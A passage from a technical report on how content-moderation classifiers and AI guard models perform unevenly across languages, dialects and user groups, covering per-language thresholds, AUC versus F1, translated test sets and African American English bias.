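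4. If the list has exactly one topic, apply it automatically. Otherwise, send the article to a person.

Coverage is the share of articles whose correct topic is on the list. If new articles resemble the ones used in the first step, coverage should average at least 90 percent, so at most about 10 percent of all articles get a wrong automatic label.

With one threshold for all languages, coverage was 90.2 percent overall, but it varied widely between languages. Vangala and Vangala then gave each language its own threshold, without retraining the model. Coverage in every language was then between 89.1 and 91.0 percent, but some languages needed far more human review than others:

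| Language of the news | Coverage with the pooled threshold | Sent to people with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |

The pooled threshold was too lenient for Somali because it depended mostly on languages with more data and more confident predictions. Only 79.5 percent of the automatic Somali labels were correct. A separate threshold raised this to 94.4 percent, but the share of Somali articles sent to people rose from 9.5 to 42.9 percent. Across all languages, the share sent to people rose from 6.6 to 10.1 percent.

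The new Somali threshold is stricter than the promised 10 percent limit requires. Wrong automatic labels fell from about 19 percent of all Somali articles to about 3 percent, so a less strict rule could have met the limit with fewer human reviews.

Tweets were harder. With a separate threshold for each language, people had to read about 85 percent of the tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga, compared with 35 percent in Igbo. The model had no training data for two of the languages, Oromo and Tigrinya. With the pooled threshold, it still labeled 9.3 percent of Oromo tweets automatically, but only 34 percent of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three sentiments. Even so, only 6 percent of all Oromo tweets got a wrong automatic label, which was within the promised limit of 10 percent. With a separate threshold, people had to read 97 percent of Oromo tweets.

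Developers of a moderation system could make the same mistake by setting one threshold mainly on its largest languages, but we can't tell from these results how large the gaps would be. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, because their tests include content safety among many other tasks. They ran 25 models that give a probability for each possible answer, and set each model's confidence threshold so that 95 percent of its accepted answers in English were correct. At the same thresholds, 90.6 percent of accepted answers were correct in Swahili and 90.0 percent in Tamil.

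### What separate thresholds can and can't repair

In the example at the start of this section, thresholds of 0.3 for language 1 and 0.6 for language 2 would remove every error. Separate thresholds work well when the only problem is a score shift. Recalibration similarly converts each language's scores into probabilities with its own increasing function, so one probability threshold can work for all of them. It can't improve a within-group AUC, because an increasing function never changes the order of scores within a language.

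The earlier bell-curve example had both problems. Bangla comments had a within-group AUC of 0.70, against 0.97 for the other languages, and harmless Bangla comments scored too high. Suppose the operator picks a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless comments in the other languages and catches 63 percent of harmful ones. There are three obvious options for Bangla:

| Threshold for Bangla | Harmless Bangla comments flagged | Harmful Bangla comments flagged |
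|---|---|---|
| Same as other languages | 10% | 30% |
| Set to equalise false positive rates | 1% | 6% |
| Set to equalise recall | 34% | 63% |

None of these gives Bangla speakers the same service as others. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows that separate thresholds can equalise recall between groups, but that equalising both error rates limits every group to the lowest of the groups' ROC curves. Here, the operator would have to make the classifier worse in the other languages. The paper argues that this rule has an advantage, because it gives developers who must follow it a reason to build a classifier that works for every group. A better model for Bangla, or more human review, would help Bangla speakers more directly.

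Du and colleagues found both problems in real models. Resetting the thresholds with 50 labelled items per language raised the accuracy of accepted answers outside English to 93.7 percent, and using 500 items raised it to 94.9 percent. But the models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in those languages, so restoring 95 percent accuracy meant accepting only 60 percent of answers in Tamil, compared with 85 percent in English.

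Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the language of each text, and Vangala and Vangala point out that this is less reliable for languages with little data. They recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. With only 20, average coverage was still about right, but its standard deviation across random samples was 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points with 200 examples.

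The labeled examples must also resemble the system's own traffic. When Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on the official development tweets and tested them on the official test tweets, coverage in Moroccan Arabic was only 80 percent, even with a threshold set specifically for Moroccan Arabic. Coverage was 90 percent when they mixed the two sets and split them at random.

Rare harm would require many more labels. At 0.1 percent prevalence, a random sample of 200 comments has an 82 percent chance of containing no harmful ones, so it usually can't be used to measure recall. Among 200 harmless comments, a 1 percent false positive rate means about two false positives, too few to set a threshold precisely.

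Harmless text is at least easy to obtain. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a check for translations that are more toxic than the original. Its developers used professionally written harmless sentences to correct the classifier's scores in each language, then set a threshold for each translation direction that flags about 5 percent of harmless translations. Directions without such data use a general threshold. This method controls false positives on clean sentences but doesn't measure how much toxicity the check misses.

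### Objections to treating groups differently

Unequal error rates don't prove that a system applies different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that they are expected whenever accurate risk estimates have different distributions in different groups. Suppose a classifier gives every comment a score of either 0.02 or 0.6, and the scores are accurate probabilities of harm. Each of two groups writes 1,000 comments, and the operator flags those scoring 0.6:

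| | Comments at 0.02 | Comments at 0.6 | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 900 | 100 | 40 of 922 (4%) |
| Group 2 | 600 | 400 | 160 of 748 (21%) |

A flagged comment is 60 percent likely to be harmful in either group, but the false positive rate is five times as high in group 2. To equalise the rates, the operator would have to leave up some of group 2's comments while removing comments from group 1 that are equally likely to be harmful.

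A team at Facebook reached a similar conclusion about its own systems in *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). If missing a harmful post is c times as bad as removing a harmless one, the total harm from mistakes is lowest when the system removes posts whose probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + c). For example, if a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, c is 0.1 and the cut-off is 91 percent. The formula does not include the prevalence of harmful posts in a group or the group's score distribution, so the cut-off should differ between groups only if c does.

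They have two further objections to equalising error rates. First, a group can lower its false positive rate by posting more messages like "Happy birthday!", which no system would remove. Second, users could exploit the rule by flooding the site with obvious harassment, which would raise their group's recall and force the operator to be more lenient with the group's other posts.

Bakalar and colleagues instead compare the share of posts scoring near the threshold that are actually harmful. If that share is 60 percent in one group and 30 percent in another, the system is applying a stricter standard to the second group. Applying the same standard to both groups can therefore require separate score thresholds, even for those who object to equal error rates on these grounds.

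Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the harm of ignoring group membership with an example from Broward County, Florida, where women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that used the same cut-off for both would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released.

Accurate probabilities don't guarantee good treatment, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could base its estimates only on neighbourhoods and turn down creditworthy people in poor ones, even if the estimates were correct on average. Similarly, a classifier that gave every Bangla comment the same score, equal to the share of Bangla comments that are harmful, would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell harmful comments from harmless ones. Comparing posts near the threshold, like comparing error rates, also depends on accurate labels.

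Operators often can't set a separate threshold for each group. Bakalar and colleagues note that internet platforms rarely collect or infer users' race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Collecting such data raises privacy concerns, and guessing it would put many people in the wrong group.

An operator can also set stricter thresholds for some people. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed to remove graphic content from Israel and Gaza, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. For hostile Instagram comments, Meta cut the required certainty from 80 to 40 percent in several countries in the region, and then to 25 percent for Palestine alone, according to the Middle East Institute.

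## Measured differences between languages

Perspective ranks Portuguese comments less well than English ones, which is a fault of ranking within a language. It also scores German comments too high, which is a score shift between languages. For the guard models of 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly publish F1, which often can't distinguish these two faults. In this section, a group is all the test items in one language.

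### Perspective's AUC in 12 languages

Lees and colleagues tested the model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021 on 1.3 million comments, with roughly equal numbers in each of 12 languages. They took comments from Perspective's own traffic, translated them into several languages and had people label them. The table gives the AUC within each language for the launched model and for a rival, a multilingual version of the language model BERT that the team had trained on online comments:

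| Language | Launched model | BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Chinese | 0.974 | 0.925 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.968 | 0.832 |
| Dutch | 0.947 | 0.842 |
| Czech | 0.934 | 0.881 |
| Korean | 0.916 | 0.855 |
| Arabic | 0.908 | 0.762 |
| Russian | 0.907 | 0.803 |
| Japanese | 0.896 | 0.649 |
| Polish | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Portuguese | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Indonesian | 0.819 | 0.812 |
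| Mean | 0.919 | 0.840 |

In Indonesian, the launched model scores a harmful comment below a harmless one 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in English. A separate threshold for Indonesian can't fix this, because the ranking itself is weak. But the model does almost as well in Chinese and romanised Hindi as in English, even though its training data were heavily skewed towards English.

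A developer who tested only in English would have picked the BERT model, which had the highest English AUC in the comparison. Its AUC in Japanese was 0.649.

The means in the last row are averages of within-language AUCs, not pooled AUCs, so they contain no information about score shifts.

In *A Change in Perspective*, Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues quote the English and Russian results correctly but give the AUC for the other ten languages as 0.87. Those ten average 0.915 in the table. The 0.87 probably comes from a different test in the same paper as the table, where an older version of Perspective had a pooled AUC of 0.877 on public comments in five languages.

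That older version used a separate model for each language and did badly on comments that mix languages, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 on two test sets. The launched model scored 0.90 and 0.94. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the older version didn't support all the languages in the mixtures.)

Lees and colleagues also tested for identity-term bias in each language, using about 2 million template sentences. For a smaller version of the new model, most of the AUCs for individual combinations of language and identity were above 0.7. But for the Japanese and Korean words for "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, which means that about half the time or more, harmless sentences with these words scored at least as high as toxic sentences without them. Jigsaw had been working on this problem in English since 2017.

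### Portuguese tweets

Buzelin and colleagues found a much larger gap between English and Portuguese when they tested Perspective in June 2024. They used tweets that people had written in each language, and sampled the English ones so that 21 percent were toxic in both sets. For each language, they chose the threshold with the best F1:

| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.942 | 0.743 |
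| Threshold | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 81% | 48% |
| Recall | 74% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.777 | 0.438 |

The main problem is again weak ranking, since even the best threshold for Portuguese gives poor results. Sharing the English threshold of 0.59 would make them worse, because Perspective would then catch at most 40 percent of the toxic Portuguese tweets.

Some of the gap probably comes from the labels. In the full English dataset, 87 percent of the tweets count as toxic, apparently because it includes offensive language as well as hate speech. Swearing is easy to detect. The Portuguese labels are about hate speech, and some look wrong. For example, a tweet that translates as "That's unfair!" is labelled as hateful.

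Buzelin and colleagues also trained their own BERT classifier, which exceeded Perspective's Portuguese AUC after training on only 100 labelled tweets. It had the advantage of learning from the same labels as the test, but a similar English classifier with that advantage and far more training data reached an AUC of only 0.934.

### The German score shift

Lees and colleagues give no AUC for German, because they concentrated on languages for which Perspective didn't yet have a good model. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gives German text higher scores than the same content in English. They collected:

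- 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries, posted between 2018 and 2021
- 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines
- summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English

The median toxicity scores of the tweets were:

| Tweets | German | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random, German-speaking countries against eight others | 0.075 | 0.023 |
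| Vaccines, German against Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Vaccines, German against English translations of the same tweets | 0.132 | 0.012 |

The first two rows could mean that people are ruder on German-language Twitter. To rule this out, Nogara and colleagues translated the vaccine tweets into English with Argos Translate, an open-source program, and scored them again. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median tweet scored 0.085 higher in German than in English. For Italian tweets, the median difference was close to zero.

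Machine translation might drop insults and slang, which would make the English versions milder than the German originals. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and they report similar results. This is the best evidence that the fault lies in Perspective, because the German and English texts are both translations. Wikipedia summaries also scored higher in German than in English, although they contain little abuse in any language.

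The researchers then simulated a site that removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. At 0.7, the value that Perspective's documentation recommended, the site would remove ten times more of the 10,000 tweets in German than in English translation. Across all thresholds, the median increase was 430 percent. Nogara and colleagues call this four times more, but a 430 percent increase is more than five times as many.

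The gap between the two versions was much larger for tweets with high German scores, which is how an overall shift of only 0.085 could have this effect. If every German score were 0.085 too high, a threshold of 0.7 would catch only the extra tweets that should have scored between 0.615 and 0.7. The gap and the German score had a correlation of 0.9, partly because the gap is calculated from the German score. An operator couldn't fix the problem by subtracting 0.085 from every German score, and would need labelled German comments to find a suitable threshold.

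The cause is unknown. German scores cluster at a few exact values, and the ten most common values, to eight decimal places, account for more than 10 percent of all German scores. Scores in other languages don't cluster this way, which suggests a technical fault. Letters such as ä and ö don't explain the clustering, because German tweets without them show it too. Nogara and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the common values, and neither did better than chance.

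The tweets had no toxicity labels, so nobody can calculate an AUC or count wrongful removals from this study. The study is evidence of a score shift, but Perspective might still rank German comments well against each other.

### What F1 can reveal about AUC

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can also be calculated from counts. If TP is the number of harmful items flagged, FP the number of harmless items flagged and FN the number of harmful items missed, then

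F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Harmless items that the guard correctly leaves alone don't appear in the formula. With recall R, false positive rate Q and prevalence π, it becomes

F1 = 2πR / (π + πR + (1 − π)Q)

Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful. A classifier with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent has an F1 of 0.24 if 1 percent of items are harmful, 0.71 at 10 percent and 0.86 at 50 percent. F1 scores for two languages are therefore comparable only if their test sets contain similar shares of harmful items.

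A useless guard can also get a high F1. A guard that flags everything has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the fraction of items that are harmful. This is 0.67 if half of the items are harmful and 0.97 if 95 percent are.

On a balanced test set, a high F1 implies good separation. If a guard gives only a verdict of safe or unsafe, its AUC is ½ × (1 + R − Q), where R is recall and Q is the false positive rate, and an F1 of 0.90 means that this AUC is between 0.89 and 0.91. A low F1 is much less informative, because a guard with perfect ranking can have an F1 near zero if its threshold is so high that it flags almost nothing. When F1 falls from one language to another, recall and the false positive rate are needed to tell what went wrong.

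### Guards that flag too little

*SingGuard* provides most of these figures for a wide range of guards. The table covers user prompts from two multilingual test sets, PolyGuardPrompts, which contains mostly harmful requests and harmless ones translated from English, and RTP-LX, which contains toxic text:

| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts precision | PolyGuardPrompts recall | RTP-LX precision | RTP-LX recall | RTP-LX F1 |
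|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 93% | 34% | 98% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 58% | 95% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 95% | 75% | 98% | 35% | 0.52 |
| WildGuard | 96% | 64% | 97% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 89% | 87% | 90% | 83% | 0.86 |
| SingGuard-8B | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% | 0.89 |

The first four guards are almost always right when they flag a prompt, but they miss most of the harmful prompts in RTP-LX. Their precision is less impressive given that the published figures imply about 75 percent of all prompts in the dataset are harmful. A guard that flagged prompts at random would therefore have a precision of about 75 percent.

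*SingGuard* attributes the low recall to under-flagging in languages other than English. But both test sets pool their languages, so the table can't confirm this, and guards built to catch dangerous requests may simply treat rude text as acceptable. A comparison with WildGuardMix, the English test set from which PolyGuardPrompts takes most of its material, is more informative:

| Guard | F1 on WildGuardMix (English) | F1 on PolyGuardPrompts (pooled) |
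|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.887 | 0.769 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.767 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.890 | 0.878 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.888 | 0.880 |

WildGuard, which was trained on English data, has a score drop of 12 points, while Qwen3Guard and SingGuard drop by about one. The two test sets aren't perfectly matched, since another guard model, GraniteGuardian, improves from 0.689 to 0.799.

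The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model. It classifies prompts as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the strict setting flags controversial prompts while the loose setting does not. On RTP-LX, switching from loose to strict raises recall from 35 to 83 percent, but it also raises the false positive rate from about 3 to 29 percent. Treating the three verdicts as a coarse score gives an AUC of about 0.81 on RTP-LX and 0.91 on PolyGuardPrompts. The low recall on RTP-LX under the loose setting is therefore largely due to the cut-off, though the model also ranks prompts less accurately on that dataset.

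RTP-LX also shows how F1 can reward over-flagging. When guards judge a chatbot's answers instead of users' prompts, GraniteGuardian has the best F1, 0.973, with a recall of 99.99 percent. About 95 percent of these answers are harmful, so a guard that flagged every answer would get about the same F1. *SingGuard* also notes GraniteGuardian's bias towards "unsafe".

Newer evaluations still tend to pool languages. In *PGuard* (2026), the best guard for prompts on PolyGuardPrompts has an F1 of 0.869. The best F1 for answers is 0.793, for YuFeng-XGuard, but *SingGuard* reports 0.814 for the same guard on the same benchmark. Differences in set-up between papers can therefore change scores by more than some of the reported gaps between languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports the false positive rate alongside recall and F1, and highlights the lowest false positive rates only among guards with a recall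 of at least 50 percent, so a guard that flags almost nothing is not highlighted.

### Ten African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, measured some of the largest drops outside English. They started with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke unsafe answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a short policy, and other language models wrote one conversation in which a chatbot follows the policy and another in which the chatbot breaks it. The team then translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate.

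They tested 15 models in three settings: everything in English, only the policy in English, and everything in an African language. The African figures pool ten languages:

| Model | All English | English policy, African conversation | All African |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 0.984 | 0.831 | 0.806 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.973 | 0.849 | 0.783 |
| DynaGuard | 0.821 | 0.678 | 0.754 |
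| CultureGuard | 0.868 | 0.699 | 0.670 |
| PolyGuard | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 0.951 | 0.815 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.637 | 0.303 | 0.418 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.502 | 0.445 | 0.376 |
| NeMoGuard | 0.369 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

About half of the conversations break the policy, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of roughly 0.67. In the all-African setting, CultureGuard only matches that score, and five other guards score below it. Even the best model drops by 18 points.

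The guards make different kinds of errors. NeMoGuard's F1 of 0.014 means that it caught only about 1 percent of the violations. CultureGuard missed a larger share of violations in English than in the African languages, yet its F1 was lower in the African languages, so it must have wrongly flagged many more of the harmless conversations in those languages. This suggests that its scores shifted upwards, and perhaps that its ranking was also weaker. Lowering the threshold would increase CultureGuard's false alarms.

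The pooled F1 also hides differences among the African languages. When everything was translated, a selection of models had an average error rate of 24 percent in Swahili, 32 percent in Zulu, 42 percent in Luganda and 44 percent in Nyanja. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The Nyanja figure is very uncertain because its test set has only 39 conversations.

Some of the poor results have little to do with language. NeMoGuard and Llama Guard 3 use fixed categories of harm and can't apply a policy supplied with the conversation, so they do badly in English too. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20B gets a nearly perfect score in English, so its 19-point drop must come from the change of language or from the translations.

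### Two guards with small gaps

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, report a gap of only about one point between English and ten Indic languages. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on safety data in all 11 languages. They also tested it on six related languages that weren't in its training data. The scores are for users' prompts:

| Test items | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 11 trained languages, pooled | 0.881 |
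| English | 0.891 |
| Ten Indic languages, mean | 0.879 |
| Tamil, the lowest of the ten | 0.872 |
| Nepali, the highest of the six untrained languages | 0.839 |
| Konkani, the lowest of the six | 0.753 |

The pooled figure describes performance on each trained language well. A classifier could not easily achieve this result by over-flagging, because Bramhecha and colleagues use a version of F1 that averages over the harmful and harmless classes. The pooled figure does not reflect performance on Konkani, where the score is 13 points lower. Bramhecha and colleagues call the losses in untrained languages marginal and put them at about 4 to 8 percent, but the losses for Konkani and Dogri are larger.

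The paper also claims that the guard never over-flags, because it wrongly refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest, an English test of excessive caution. But the reported percentages fit a calculation with 449 unsafe prompts and one safe prompt, while XSTest contains 250 safe prompts. The reported zero is therefore not evidence of a low false positive rate.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a classifier that worked well even in languages missing from its training data. They grouped 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented them, then trained the classifier on 13 widely used languages from those clusters. Averaged over six safety benchmarks, the larger version had an F1 of 0.863 in English and 0.847 across 11 low-resource languages it wasn't trained on, ranging from 0.826 in Icelandic to 0.863 in Javanese.

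Training on a related language can work as well as training on the language itself. A version of the classifier trained only on Hindi scored an F1 of 0.861 on Sindhi, and one trained only on Sindhi scored 0.856.

But three of the six benchmarks, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K, contain only harmful prompts, so false positives can't lower their scores. The results for Thai show why this matters:

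| Benchmark | English F1 | Thai F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| StrongREJECT (all harmful) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| RedTeam-2K (all harmful) | 0.828 | 0.884 |
| JBB-Behaviors (half harmless) | 0.781 | 0.686 |

CREST catches about as many harmful prompts in Thai as in English, or more. On the benchmark that also has harmless prompts, its Thai score is barely better than the 0.67 it would get by flagging everything. CREST therefore seems to flag too many harmless Thai prompts, and the six-benchmark average mostly hides this.

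The guards with good results had trained on the tested languages or close relatives, and their test data resembled their training data. Bramhecha and colleagues took their training and test data from the same source and translated both with Google Translate. By contrast, none of the 15 models in *UbuntuGuard* had trained on African-language policies and conversations, and all of them had to judge longer texts against policies they hadn't seen.

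### Do translated tests create the gaps?

If a translation makes a harmful prompt harmless but the test keeps the original label, the test counts a guard's correct classification as an error. Some of the measured gap between languages would then come from these wrong labels.

Errors in translation and scoring can make a model look worse in one language than in another, as happened with a mathematics test. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used set of 250 school maths problems, which professionals had translated into ten languages, in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* GPT-5 got 97.6 percent right in English and 80.0 percent in French. One question about girls who are *not* in the scouts had been mistranslated into German as a question about girls who are. The scoring program also misread numbers in the French format, such as 2.000 for two thousand. After the researchers corrected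 the questions and the program, the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

The guard evaluations in *SingGuard* and *IndicGuard* count an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't find a verdict in it. A guard that formats its answers badly in one language would therefore appear to misjudge that language's content.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) estimates how often translation changes the label. A language model judged the English and translated versions of each prompt separately. It gave both versions the same verdict for 92.6 percent of items. Of the prompts it judged harmful in English, it judged 6.7 percent harmless in translation. Some of these changes are the model's mistakes, since it agreed with the original labels on only 88.7 percent of the English prompts.

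If all of the 6.7 percent were real changes of meaning, a perfect guard would have a recall of 93.3 percent and an F1 of about 0.97 instead of 1. Translation errors on this scale could account for the whole English–Indic gap in *IndicGuard* and the average gap in *CREST*. They could explain only a small part of the 19-point drop for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, unless the translations into African languages were much worse.

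Abdullahi and colleagues tried to exclude bad translations. They had GPT-based software rate each one, asked native speakers of four languages to review 20 items each, and discarded every item whose policy or conversation scored below 70 percent. They dropped a further language, Tumbuka, because almost all its translations failed. Luganda and Nyanja, which had high error rates, also had poor policy translations before the filtering, so translation quality may explain some of the errors. Ewe doesn't fit this explanation. Its translations had some of the best ratings, yet the guards made errors on 41 percent of Ewe conversations even with the policy in English. But no Ewe speaker checked the ratings, and software that handles Ewe poorly may also misjudge translations into it.

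Translated tests can also make gaps look too small. Their prompts describe harms that English speakers thought of, often in the plain wording that translation programs produce. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) criticizes translated benchmarks for this and instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, platforms and laws. The larger CREST model had an F1 of only 0.568 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset about local cultural norms. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that machine translation limits what they can conclude from their other results.

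Two translated tests can agree and still share this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.861 on both PolyGuardPrompts and its developers' own multilingual test, and presents the match as reassuring. Both tests consist of translated English data, so they could lack the same local slang and local harms.

Translating text first sometimes helps a classifier detect toxicity. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares off-the-shelf classifiers on original text with a pipeline that translates the text first. With one fixed classifier, translating first gave a higher AUC in 12 of 16 languages. AUC here measures ranking within a language, so the classifier must have been ranking the originals in those 12 languages badly, even though the translations kept enough of the toxicity for it to detect.

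Some newer benchmarks combine translated and original material. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), LinguaSafe mixes translated, adapted and natively written prompts in 12 languages. For *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues started with unsafe web content from Singapore and produced more than 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. People checked that the translations preserved the original toxicity. If developers published separate results for the translated and native prompts in each language, readers could see how much of a gap between languages comes from translation.

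## Measured differences between dialects and user groups

Test sets usually record the language of each item, but rarely its dialect or who wrote it. A language detector that works as intended labels a tweet in African American English (AAE) as English, so the tweet counts only toward the overall English score. However, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, cite earlier work in which widely used detectors were more likely to mistake AAE for a language other than English.

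Missing information about authors can also hide problems. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single user wrote 99 percent of the racist tweets in one popular dataset of hateful tweets. A classifier could get a high AUC for racism on that dataset by learning that user's style.

Each group in this section consists of texts in one dialect, texts by one group of authors, or texts that mention one identity.

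### African American English in 2019

Twitter accounts don't usually state their owner's race, so both 2019 teams used a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Blodgett's team matched geolocated US tweets with census data for the neighbourhoods where the tweets were posted. From this data, the model learned which words were typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations, and it estimates how much of a text's language matches each. Sap and colleagues applied it to single tweets, so they measured dialect. Davidson and colleagues averaged its estimates over all of a user's tweets, which is closer to measuring a group of authors.

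Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two datasets that crowd workers had labelled. The error rates on held-out tweets were:

| | 25,000 tweets: AAE | 25,000 tweets: white-aligned | 100,000 tweets: AAE | 100,000 tweets: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Wrongly called offensive (first dataset) or abusive (second) | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
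| Wrongly called "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 30.5% |

On the smaller dataset, the classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, yet it flagged almost half of the AAE tweets that the workers hadn't called offensive. Its error rate on AAE tweets was only 5.7 percent, so these inoffensive tweets can have made up at most 12 percent of the AAE test tweets. They were rare because of how researchers had collected the data. Garg and colleagues note that only a few percent of tweets are toxic, so dataset builders often search for toxic ones by keyword. Davidson and colleagues say that this dataset over-represents AAE because the keywords used to collect it were common among AAE speakers.

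The last two rows of the table suggest that both classifiers gave AAE tweets higher scores overall, since they wrongly flagged more AAE tweets and labelled fewer problem tweets in AAE as "none". A separate threshold for AAE might therefore have removed part of the gap. Neither team reported AUCs, so how well the classifiers ranked tweets within AAE is unknown. The error rates also depend on the workers' labels, and workers were less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect.

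Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on 1.1 million tweets from users whose language was mostly Black-aligned and 14.5 million from users whose language was mostly white-aligned. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the study compares flag rates, not false positive rates. The team then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually. The table gives the flag rate for Black-aligned tweets divided by the rate for white-aligned ones:

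| Training data | Predicted class | All tweets | Tweets with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 91,951 tweets | Hate speech | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 91,951 tweets | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 20,360 tweets | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 16,849 tweets | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a few words. The word in the table was 15 times as common in Black-aligned tweets. But vocabulary doesn't explain the whole gap, because among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on 91,951 tweets still labelled Black-aligned ones as hate speech 2.7 times as often.

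Some later work reports similar differences. *How AI Fails* (2025), which presents a teaching tool about dialect bias, reports a higher false positive rate for AAE than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes. But the median AAE post scored only about 0.05, so most AAE posts would fall below any ordinary threshold for flagging. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, are about 4 percent less accurate on African American language. Tests of newer filters have more mixed results.

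### Five English dialects and three prompt filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects. The groups are therefore dialects, and the content stays the same across them. NSFW-T, a small open classifier, gave these results:

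| Variety of English | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | AUC of the yes/no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 0.78 |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 0.78 |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.66 |
| Singlish | 74.1% | 21.3% | 0.76 |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 0.77 |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 0.83 |
| All six | 75.4% | 22.8% | 0.76 |

The last column uses the formula ½ × (1 + recall − false positive rate), and the last row can be calculated from the others because every variety has the same number of prompts. In African American English, the filter flags more harmful and more harmless prompts than in standard English but separates them equally well, which again looks like a score shift. In Chicano English, it flags many more harmless prompts but few extra harmful ones, so a new threshold would probably help less. The results for Indian English are close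 to those for standard English, and the filter does better in Jamaican English than in standard English. The pooled AUC of 0.76 is close to the figure for standard English and hides the 0.66 for Chicano English.

NSFW-T seems to react to features of the dialects themselves, not to unfamiliar spelling in general. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the typos had shifted a language model's representation of the prompts as much as each dialect did. This changed the filter's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

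OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, missed most of the harmful prompts in every variety of English and almost never flagged a harmless one. It flagged 30.0 percent of the harmful prompts in standard English, 28.5 percent in Singlish, 26.9 percent in African American English and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English. Typos alone accounted for more than half of the drop from standard to Jamaican English. In a smaller test of other languages, the service's recall fell from 27.7 percent in standard Arabic to 25.2 percent in Egyptian Arabic, and from 31.9 percent in standard German to 24.1 percent in Bavarian.

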